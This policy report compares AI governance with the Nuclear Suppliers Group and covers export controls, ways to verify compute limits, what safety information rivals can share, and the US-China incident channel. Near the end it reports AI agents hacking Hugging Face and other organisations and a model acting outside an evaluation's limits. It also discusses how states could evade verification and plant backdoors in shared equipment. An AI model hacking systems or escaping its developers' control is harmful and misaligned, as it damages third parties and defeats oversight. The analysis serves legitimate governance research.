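A member that refuses to export a dual-use item notifies the others. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, no member then approves the same transfer without first consulting the government that refused it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this a "no undercut" policy. It gives the refusing government a chance to object before the sale, whereas a Wassenaar member may report an undercut up to 60 days after approving the licence. But the refusing government cannot veto the sale. Gheorghe overstates the rule in writing that a transfer does not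 take place if even one member opposes it, as the Russian and Chinese sales to India and Pakistan show.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group changes its guidelines and admits new members only by consensus. Nonproarchive's *Pages 43-44 from FCO 177-695* (2023) describes how the dual-use agreement let participating governments block "undesirable governments" from joining. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains that a procedure adopted at Lucerne in 1993 required consensus to invite a new state.

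### Russian fuel and Chinese reactors

India has nuclear weapons and has never accepted full-scope safeguards, so the 1992 rule should have cut it off from most nuclear imports. Russia kept selling to it. In 1994, British officials were already concerned about a Russian deal to supply India with enriched uranium and a power plant. From the late 1990s to 2007, Russia claimed both exceptions for fuel and equipment it sold to India, including fuel for the American-built reactors at Tarapur. Other members objected that Russia had not shown that safety was at risk, and that the older agreement it cited was only a framework for cooperation, with no specific supply commitment.

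Membership did not stop these sales, but it obliged Russia to justify them under rules it had accepted and gave the other members grounds to challenge them. The United States had required full-scope safeguards in its own law since 1978, so Russia was in effect supplying what another member would not.

China had a similar relationship with Pakistan. It joined the group in 2004 and that year claimed the exception for existing contracts in order to supply Pakistan with reactors. Other members replied that the document China cited was not a supply agreement. China has nevertheless relied on the exception for later reactor sales.

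China accepted full-scope safeguards as the general rule for its customers when it joined the group. This was a real concession, although China may have joined partly because its policy was already changing. But it did not change its conduct towards Pakistan, the customer that worried other members most. The members' best chance to define which contracts qualified for the exception was before China entered, because afterwards they could not adopt a stricter reading without its consent.

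The group has no penalty for a member that stretches an exception. It could suspend cooperation with that member, but the others would lose whatever influence they had over it without stopping the sales. Koremenos and colleagues expected this weakness in groups that can punish a violation only by interrupting their own cooperation.

### The exemption for India, and the block on its entry

In 2008 the United States asked the group to exempt India from full-scope safeguards. The exemption needed the consent of all 45 members, including Russia and China. Nonproarchive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) reproduces the terms, which let members sell India nuclear goods for civilian facilities under IAEA inspection. In return, India promised to follow the group's guidelines, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, separate its civilian and military facilities and accept wider inspections of the civilian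 ones.

The exemption removed most of the reason for the dispute over Russian sales. The members had changed the rule to permit what Russia wanted to sell, so Russia did not have to change its conduct. China, as a member, could have blocked the exemption but did not. The exemption gave India a concession that Pakistan lacked, and it made American objections to Chinese sales to Pakistan less persuasive. A body that includes rivals can therefore lose authority when its leading member seeks an exception for a friend.

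Since 2016 China has led the opposition to admitting India, and because the group decides by consensus, this has kept India out. In Reitmann's summary of the debate, supporters say that India's entry would strengthen nonproliferation. Opponents reply that India already follows the guidelines, that another member would make consensus harder to reach, and that a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT does not belong in the group. Critics also point out that nuclear material still passes between India's civilian and military facilities. Pakistan wants to join too, but its proliferation record is an obstacle.

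In 2017 India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, where China has no seat. This suggests that China's veto mattered, since India was equally outside the NPT in both cases. But the comparison is imperfect, because the NPT is much more relevant to a nuclear group and other members shared China's doubts. India's exclusion also does limited practical harm, since India can already buy nuclear goods under the exemption and has promised to follow the rules. Membership gave China a say over a neighbour's status that it would not have had outside the group, without giving it a reason to support India's entry.

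Reitmann reports that members also now share less about refused exports and proliferation trends, because they are unwilling to give geopolitical competitors sensitive information. As a result, a buyer that one member has refused may find it easier to get the same item from another. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) describes a wider decline in nuclear cooperation. Russia helped negotiate limits on Iran's nuclear programme and supported sanctions on North Korea, but since invading Ukraine it has relied on both countries for arms and opposed pressure on them. The common interest that sustained cooperation in the 1970s was therefore not permanent.

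### The Khan network

The group's worst failure was the leak of centrifuge technology to Pakistan from American allies, which had nothing to do with the Soviet Union's presence in the group. The technology came from Urenco, the enrichment consortium of the Netherlands, Britain and West Germany, which used advanced centrifuges. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, gave Pakistan Urenco's designs in 1974 and soon returned home to lead the country's enrichment programme. By 1977 he was buying parts through contacts among Urenco's European suppliers, and Pakistan had working centrifuges in 1978. Much of what Pakistan bought was dual-use equipment that the group's list did not cover.

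Pakistan then became a source itself, and Iran and North Korea obtained its centrifuge technology, which Gheorghe considers decisive for both programmes. Pakistani officials blamed Khan's network and denied responsibility, though some experts doubt that the government was uninvolved. Braun and Chyba call such trade "second-tier proliferation" and consider it a strong challenge to controls that rely on the main suppliers. They draw on revelations from countries including Malaysia, South Africa and Turkey. South Africa had joined the group in 1995 and Turkey in 2000, so membership did not guarantee that the trade stayed out of a country.

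Keeping suppliers outside the group has a drawback, as Pakistan's exports show. Admitting Pakistan earlier might have given the other members more influence over it, but Russia's and China's conduct suggests that Pakistan could have joined and still supplied its preferred customers. It would also have seen the other members' notices of refused exports, as Russia does in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

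### Did supplier controls slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Gheorghe assembled a history of nuclear trade from 1939 to 2014, covering the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. She compared it with the number of states that acquired nuclear weapons.

| Period | States that acquired nuclear weapons | Average years per new nuclear state | State of the group |
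|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | 7 | About 4 | Not yet founded |
| 1975–1990 | 2 | 8 | Guidelines in place, but no full meetings after 1977 |
| 1991–2014 | 1 | 24 | Regular meetings and stricter rules |

South Africa also gave up its weapons during the last period, so the total did not grow. Gheorghe found that sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975 and that the few later sales came with strict inspections. She argues that competition between suppliers had made it easier to build a bomb and that the group suppressed this competition.

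The timing fits her argument, but other things also changed. The NPT had taken effect in 1970, and Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that American sanctions became a credible threat in the late 1970s and discouraged states from starting weapons programmes, though they rarely stopped existing ones. There were also so few new nuclear states that one or two different decisions would change the pattern.

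Gheorghe describes the group as a highly effective cartel from 1975, while Stewart thinks it became a working regime only in the 1990s. Stewart's archival evidence makes it hard to credit the group with all of the slowdown between 1975 and 1990. It did not meet for most of that time, and Pakistan advanced by buying goods that the guidelines did not control. The guidelines may still have helped, since a government could follow them without attending meetings.

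South Korea is an example of how the controls could work. In the early 1970s it sought a reprocessing plant from France and heavy-water reactors from Canada, which together would have brought it much closer to a bomb. The United States pressed France to withdraw in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. Washington also threatened to end nuclear trade with South Korea, which began to back down in January 1976. Gheorghe counts this as a success for the cartel. But the decisive pressure came from the United States and its allies acting bilaterally, so the case provides little evidence about the value of including the Soviet Union.

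Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that supplier controls can work in the long run. He studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and argues that if states can build centrifuges secretly with their own resources, institutions that focus on technology will be inadequate. Governments would then have to reduce states' desire for weapons. Coe and Vaynman are more optimistic about the wider nonproliferation regime. They used data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the NPT, and their theory implies that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. In their account, the superpowers had to work together to coerce some states, and could do this only because most others complied voluntarily.

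These studies indicate that joint action by the main suppliers probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. They do not separate the group's effect from the effects of the NPT, sanctions and direct US pressure.

### How far the analogy reaches

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group deny exports to certain buyers and practise limited mutual restraint as sellers, each giving up some sales on condition that its competitors do the same. They have never used the group to limit their own nuclear weapons. The superpowers negotiated those limits in separate bilateral treaties, which covered particular weapons and provided for verification, and China usually stayed out of them. A limit on training frontier AI models would resemble those treaties more than the group's export rules, because it would restrict what the strongest states could build for themselves.

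The group is a better precedent for keeping dangerous AI from third parties. The United States and China could, for example, agree not to supply terrorist groups or reckless governments with models that help build biological weapons. Each would need the other's cooperation, because a buyer that one refused could otherwise turn to the other. They would not have to trust each other with their most advanced systems or settle who was ahead. A proposal that China's AI safety institute circulated in 2025 called for curbing the spread of dangerous models, which suggests some shared interest in doing so.

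However, refusing to sell a model achieves little once its developer has published the weights, so an AI suppliers' agreement would have to cover publication as well as sales. Such an agreement might work better for advanced chips and the machines that make them, which have few suppliers, though the United States currently withholds many of these from China.

China's position on open-weight models may also be closer to France's position on nuclear exports in 1975 than to the Soviet Union's. The Soviet Union had few nuclear exports to lose and already favoured strict rules. France had contracts to protect, wanted to appear independent, and accepted only rules that left its policy largely intact. Chinese developers gain users by publishing their models, so a strict limit on release would hurt China more than the early nuclear guidelines hurt the Soviet Union. American developers and chipmakers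 also have customers to protect.

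## Can limits on AI be verified if the rival is not a member?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group doesn't check whether its members apply the rules, but a limit on building advanced AI would need checking. Governments can probably find most very large data centres without the owner's help, but they can't reliably tell from outside what the chips are computing. They need the rival's consent to find that out, and a state can consent without joining any institution.

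### What outsiders can learn

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before each method of detecting it fails. It measures size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts.

Satellite images reveal a 10,000-chip facility mainly through its cooling equipment. It needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. Analysts can already use this method, though the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities. Images also don't show what the chips are doing.

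Electricity use reveals the same large facilities. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check them all. But a 100-chip facility would be hard to pick out, because millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power. Precise readings also have to come from utilities, and a rival government could order its utilities not to share them. Power monitoring therefore needs more cooperation than satellite monitoring.

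Sales records show who bought the chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. It had located the buildings that house only about 15 percent of the total, but it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Future sales should be easier to follow because few companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment for them. Chips that Chinese companies make for sale in China would leave fewer records abroad.

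Sellers can also attach checks to the chips they export. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ways to confirm where a chip is, who is using it and whether the use is prohibited. They think exporters, US officials or accredited auditors could start doing these checks within about a year. A Chinese buyer might accept the checks to get the chips even if its government had signed no agreement, although Beijing could forbid its companies to accept them.

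Intelligence agencies can look for what the other methods miss, including hidden sites and plans to break an agreement. They already do this kind of work, but nobody can predict how much they will find. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) doubt that spying could give reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres. A government that learned of a breach from a secret source might also be unable to prove it to anyone else.

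Whether these methods are enough depends on how strict the limit is. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals to ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A facility with 10,000 chips, roughly the smallest that satellites reliably detect, would take about eight years to reach 10²⁷ operations but only a month to reach 10²⁵. Outside observation could therefore help enforce a high limit, but would do little to enforce a low one.

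Deliberate concealment makes even the high limit harder to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one with 100,000 would be difficult to hide. On the same assumptions, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁷ operations in under ten months. As training methods improve, developers will also need less computation to reach a dangerous capability, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would make violations harder to detect.

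### What needs the rival's consent

A consenting state usually begins by declaring its data centres, chips and large training runs. Inspectors must then check that the declared computing was what the state said it was and that no large-scale computing went undeclared, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats as two separate problems.

The table draws on their assessment and on estimates from Harack and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

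| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Conflicts with sales records or satellite images | Anything the state leaves out that no other evidence reveals | Usable now |
| On-site inspections | Extra chips, altered equipment, machines running when they should be off | Sites nobody has identified, and activity between visits | Long used for nuclear and chemical treaties, but new to AI |
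| Security features in chips | Which programs and models a chip ran | Activity on older chips, or on chips with hidden flaws | Some features exist, and new ones would take years to spread |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Differences between the actual work and the declared work | Activity the recording does not cover, or that nobody can yet interpret | Perhaps months to build simple versions, but analysis needs research |
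| Power meters combined with repeating some of the work | Computing that the declared work does not account for | Work designed to pass the check | Unsolved technical problems |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Staff who lie convincingly | Feasible within a year |
| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden sites and false declarations | A small, loyal group | Feasible within a year |

Whistleblower programmes need only partial consent from the rival. Scher and Thiergart propose asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance. A foreign government can offer both on its own, but only the rival can promise not to punish employees who talk to inspectors.

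The technical methods require each side to trust the equipment. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China would therefore have trouble confirming that a monitoring feature in an Nvidia chip did nothing else, and the United States would have the same trouble with a Huawei chip. Separate devices attached to the network are easier to accept because they don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two sides could make them together in an older factory and inspect them.

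*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, without using any processor that both sides must trust. The recording provides raw evidence of what the chips did, but inspectors would still need ways to work out whether that activity broke the rules.

None of this amounts to a working system. Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial further research, a determined state could get around both the chip features and the attached devices. In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that rules on computing in data centres were not yet verifiable, but would be after five years of serious effort. They expected detailed rules for AI in weapons to remain hard to verify even then. These forecasts assume that governments pay for the research and install the equipment, but governments have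 little reason to do so before they want an agreement.

### Transparency against security

An inspector who sees enough of a data centre to confirm that a state is complying may also see things the state has good reason to hide, such as the parameters of a company's best model, new training methods, or the work of an intelligence agency. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political difficulty for some AI agreements.

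They propose to reduce it by having computers do most of the inspecting. While a data centre runs, its equipment produces a short string of characters for each piece of data it uses, including code and model parameters. The string, called a cryptographic commitment, does not reveal the data, but anyone who later sees the data can confirm that it matches. The inspected state hands over only the strings at first, and later sends the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured. Software there confirms the match, runs the agreed tests and releases only the results.

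The neutral data centre would also keep the inspecting state's tests secret from the inspected state, because a developer that knew every test question could prepare a model to pass. However, no such data centre exists, and a security flaw in one would expose both sides' secrets.

States can also take simpler precautions, such as keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment so that a visit reveals less, or agreeing to delay some checks until the information matters less. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, limits what the flights reveal by controlling the sensors. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the observed country may inspect the aircraft beforehand or insist on supplying its own.

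### A worked example: random inspections

Suppose a state declares 40 data centres and is breaking the agreement at one of them. If inspectors visit 10 of the 40 at random in each round, they have a 25 percent chance of visiting that site in any one round. Their chance of visiting it at least once in four rounds is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 percent.

| Assumption | Chance of finding the breach in one round | In four rounds |
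|---|---|---|
| Inspectors always recognise the breach | 25% | 68% |
| Inspectors recognise it on 60 percent of visits | 15% | 48% |
| Intelligence correctly narrows the search to 20 sites | 50% | 94% |
| The breach is at a site the state never declared | 0% | 0% |

Inspectors could be sure of visiting all 40 sites in four rounds if they never visited the same site twice. But the state would then know which sites would not be inspected again and could move the prohibited work there. Also, if the rounds are three months apart and a training run takes three months, only one round falls during the run, so inspectors have only a 25 percent chance of catching it in progress.

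A state that means to cheat will choose the route less likely to expose it. If inspections were the only check, it would use an undeclared site. If intelligence agencies also had a 20 percent chance of spotting that site in each period, they would find it about 59 percent of the time over four periods, so cheating would be risky at both declared and undeclared sites. Without inspections, however, the agencies may locate a data centre but not establish what its chips are doing.

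The IAEA combines accounting for nuclear material, on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In Iran, the agency benefited from satellite images and documents that governments gave it about undeclared enrichment work.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It cites the Iranian case and combines the two kinds of evidence. A party that suspected a hidden site could demand an inspection, as parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can. The draft also includes a promise, taken from Cold War arms treaties, not to interfere with the other side's satellites and similar means of observation. These methods can work without the rival's consent, but its cooperation can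 make them work better.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988, before ratifying the limit those measurements were meant to check. They had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground tests above 150 kilotons, in 1974. They did not ratify it until 1990, largely because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet tests accurately from abroad. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit.

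The two governments also favoured different methods. The Americans wanted to bury a cable near each explosion. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. Soviet officials preferred seismic measurements, which are less intrusive. In the Joint Verification Experiment, they tried both. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, that September.

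In June 1990 the two governments signed a verification protocol that allowed both methods, and they ratified the treaty later that year. The protocol also addressed the tradeoff with security by letting the testing side fit equipment to keep the other side's cables from picking up signals that might reveal the weapon's design.

The visits also helped each side learn more from a distance. Seismic waves travel differently through the rock beneath Semipalatinsk than beneath Nevada, so measurements at the Soviet site helped the Americans interpret signals they recorded abroad. A few visits to AI data centres might have a similar benefit. If inspectors measured the heat and power use of a site whose equipment they knew, analysts could better interpret satellite images of other sites.

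The two governments arranged the experiment between themselves, without a common institution, while CoCom's controls were still in force. Consent to verification is therefore separate from membership of an institution. India, for example, accepted IAEA inspections of its civilian nuclear facilities but remains outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Membership does not guarantee effective verification either. Iran belonged to the IAEA and had accepted inspections under the NPT, yet it built enrichment facilities without declaring them.

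Checking AI would be harder than checking those tests in one important respect. Each side knew where the other tested its weapons, and a large explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, but a training run produces no such signal. AI inspectors would need access for much longer than a single experiment, and a rival might reasonably demand a say in how they used it. Membership could give the rival that say, but so could a treaty between the two governments.

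### Who should design the tools?

Supporters of inclusion argue that a rival will accept verification only if it helped design the tools. If the United States and its allies built a monitoring device by themselves and then presented it to China, Chinese engineers would have good reason to suspect a hidden function. Bucknall and colleagues compared several areas of AI safety research and found that verification was among those best suited to cooperation between rivals.

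Some of this cooperation has begun without any government joining an institution. In November 2026 a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, and three ways to check them, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They also consider how the two countries could do research that both would trust. The achievement is modest because the paper does not commit either government, and the researchers say that finding practical arrangements will take further research and testing.

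Others argue that allies should build the tools first, because designing them jointly would teach the rival how to defeat them. The concern has some support from researchers who want verification to work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that verification research could serve as a guide for evaders. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint projects can expose sensitive information or let a partner plant a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in shared equipment. Engineers who toured data centres to design the monitors would also learn where the most valuable computing takes place.

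Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines how allied governments could start with the network of AI safety institutes, develop common safeguards and later try out audits of data centres. Only countries that accepted the resulting inspections could import advanced chips. The allies could begin without waiting for China, and would learn from inspecting one another. But access to chips matters most to countries that must import them. China is building its own supply, so it may not accept inspections designed by others in return for access.

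The fear of revealing weaknesses seems overstated for the basic designs. Much of the research is already public, so Chinese engineers could read it even if they were excluded from the design work. A system that works only while the inspected state does not know its design would also be a poor basis for a long agreement. It is more important to protect the test questions, intelligence sources and locations of sensitive sites, and joint design need not reveal any of these. Baker and colleagues suggest building small computing clusters that both sides can secure, where engineers could test equipment without entering a working data centre.

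The case for letting allies start first is stronger. Harack and colleagues, who want cooperative verification, think that one state or a small group could begin tracking chips and sharing information, then widen the effort as politics allowed. American scientists likewise developed their cable method before testing it with Soviet scientists. Allies could build prototypes now and ask Chinese engineers to find faults in them before the design is final. If they asked only after the tools were finished, China might reject the tools and the allies would have to start again. That would set back a device by months, but a chip feature by years, because it takes that long to spread.

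Neither argument settles who should be a member. China would have to take part in the final testing, but it could do so through a bilateral project. If China had a seat in a body that received intelligence about hidden sites, its delegation might learn which Chinese sites the other members suspected. Professional inspectors who kept this intelligence from all member governments would reduce that risk.

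### What the US-China talks have taken up

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue of 2026 in September, as part of their trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month the two presidents agreed to continue it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes statements from both governments, and neither statement mentions inspections, declarations of data centres or any other way to check that a promise is kept.

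Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. Inspectors would need common tests, so this could help later, but it does not by itself let either country check the other. ChinaTechNews also reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

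*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. They discussed superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, but did not specifically define it. Their pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions is more concrete, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it will work. The pledge also falls in the area that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify, since inspectors would need to see how each country's forces use their weapons.

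In July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It could fund such tools without China's agreement, and the dialogue would be an obvious place to propose testing them together. However, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that concerns about access, verification and security could disrupt the talks themselves. A proposal to test equipment at a purpose-built site would raise fewer of those concerns than a request to enter a Chinese or American company's data centre.

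## What safety information can be shared with a rival?

A government can usually warn a rival about a dangerous AI incident, or explain in general terms how it tests models, without giving up much. It has more to lose by explaining how to get the most out of a model or how to defeat its safeguards, because the rival could use those details. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to exchange some of the safer information through bilateral talks, without a shared institution. By early December, neither government had announced that their channel for warnings was working.

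### The risks of joint research

Safety research can make AI more capable as well as safer. For example, developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it less likely to produce harmful text but also more useful. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks for a state that does such research with a rival. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including capabilities the state would rather keep to itself. It might help the rival catch up. It might expose secrets outside AI, since a joint study of how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure would require a description of that infrastructure. Finally, the rival might use the work to do harm, for example by tampering with shared software.

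They rated four areas of research against these risks.

| Research area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
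| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the best candidates for sharing because they mostly record what all the parties already know. Rivals could agree on a common definition of an AI incident, for example, or on standards for protecting model weights that don't describe any company's actual defences. The main danger is political. Bucknall and colleagues note that Chinese organisations have promoted international telecommunications standards that favour them, and that trade rules then help justify enforcing those standards on foreign companies in China, but they consider this an exception.

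Verification is nearly as safe because it checks claims a state has already made, so the two sides can agree beforehand on what a check will reveal. Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster built for safety research can also train dangerous models, although partners are more likely to notice this on a system they share.

Sharing evaluations with a rival is risky partly because a good test has to draw out the best a model can do, which testers call elicitation, and the rival could use new elicitation techniques to improve its own systems. For example, asking models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their models. A test for a dangerous ability also gives a developer who wants that ability a way to measure progress, and tests on biological or nuclear weapons can contain specialist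 knowledge.

The ratings are expert judgements from April 2025 and cover only the risks. An exchange can be safe because it contains nothing useful, so a low risk rating is not enough to recommend it. Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against cooperation in the two riskier areas. The risk varies a great deal within each one. For example, a test for false or biased content reveals much less than a test of a model's skill at hacking.

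### What a rival would gain

Because the risk varies so much within each research area, governments would do better to decide by the kind of information.

| Information | What the rival gains | What the sender risks |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Time to protect itself | Embarrassment, and clues to its models' weaknesses |
| Evaluation methods | Better tests of its own models | Little for general methods, more for elicitation techniques |
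| Evaluation results | Knowledge of what the sender's models can do | Revealing the size of its lead, or which abilities are within reach |
| Safeguards | Safer models of its own | Help for anyone trying to get around the same safeguards |
| Vulnerabilities | A chance to fix software that both countries use | A means of attack until everyone has fixed the flaw |
| Model internals | Much of what it needs to run or copy the model | Its technical lead |

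Incident warnings are the easiest safety information to justify sharing because the sender often wants the rival to act on them. If an AI agent escapes its developer's control and starts breaking into computers, the developer's government benefits when other countries stop it. The warning can describe what the attack looks like without explaining how the developer trained the model.

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets. They suggest that a state could similarly share a reliable way to stop AI systems from replicating or improving themselves without human approval.

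Other safeguards work less well once people understand them. A filter that blocks questions about making pathogens is easier to evade if the attacker knows which phrases trigger it. Before sharing a safeguard, a government should ask whether it would still work if the rival understood it in full detail.

A government that finds a flaw in widely used software can safely tell a rival once a fix is available, but an earlier warning gives the rival's hackers a head start. Neither warnings nor exchanges of test methods require a developer to hand over its model's weights.

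### What the Network's members share

The Network mostly shares evaluation methods. In 2024 it ran a pilot test of Llama 3.1, a model Meta had already released for anyone to download. Bucknall and colleagues note that the pilot used software from two members, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. By July 2025 the members were jointly testing AI agents, including the agents' hacking skills. In July 2026 Britain's institute published an account of the members' discussions in Seoul about best practice and open questions in measurement.

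The Network has already published much of this, so non-members can use it. A Chinese laboratory can read the account of the Seoul meeting, download the software and repeat the test on Llama. But it cannot help decide what the members measure next, see the test questions they have kept private, or learn which of their methods failed.

Access to unreleased models depends much more on trust. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. A company that allows such testing gives outsiders privileged access to a valuable product, and might refuse if a Chinese institute would also take part or see the detailed results.

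Members could therefore contribute less to the Network in future if it admitted China. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group now share less about refused exports because Russia and China can see the information. Members of the Network could limit the loss by keeping sensitive tests to smaller groups, as the Americans and British did with o1.

China could also help with multilingual tests. Judging how a model behaves in a language takes people who know that language and its culture well, so Bucknall and colleagues think global cooperation would be especially useful for these tests. They also point to early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test data private during an evaluation. If such environments become reliable, a Chinese institute could test an American model, or the reverse, with less risk to both sides.

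### How the US-China dialogue began

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Trump and Xi discussed it again in Beijing two years later. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it.

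Incidents that summer gave both governments more reason to talk. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source AI platform Hugging Face. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* adds that Anthropic's models compromised three other organisations the same month, and that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot was later found acting outside the limits of a safety evaluation. Since models from both countries had been involved in such incidents, each government could expect to both send and receive warnings.

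On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. The United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), a news report, described an emergency hotline and named out-of-control agents as one of the main risks for the two sides to agree on.

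Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the incident channel in Washington later that week. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. It is unclear whether the exchange of testing methods he expected took place at the Shenzhen summit nine days later. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks, but the article does not mention testing or the incident channel. Bessent's remarks after the summit, as AsiaOne reported them, covered the leaders' pledge on military decisions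 but not testing or the channel.

### What the incident channel still lacks

The US and Chinese governments have not publicly defined which incidents call for an alert, as Berkowitz pointed out in September. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* described the channel as still under development. Five days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* added that the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel may have progressed in private, but in early December there was no public evidence that it was operating. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

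An incident from the spring shows why the definition matters. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a column on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, recounts a CNN report from 18 September that an American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran, and US forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst noticed the mistake.

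The columnist suggests that this report led to the incident channel, but neither government has connected the two, and the idea of a dialogue dates from May. The case is still useful for judging possible definitions. A channel limited to runaway agents would not have covered it, because no model escaped anyone's control. A channel for any AI error that might cause a clash between the two countries would have covered it, but would also have required the US military to tell China about a failed intelligence operation.

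The two sides may also disagree about who decides whether a threat is serious. According to the column, China wants reciprocity and does not want the United States to set the threshold alone. In 凤凰网's *围绕AI议题，中美后续沟通重点是什么？* (2026), the Chinese scholar Sun Bingyan says the governments must work out which matters are safety risks and which concern rules for developing AI. Otherwise, China could see an American warning about a Chinese model as an attempt to slow its development.

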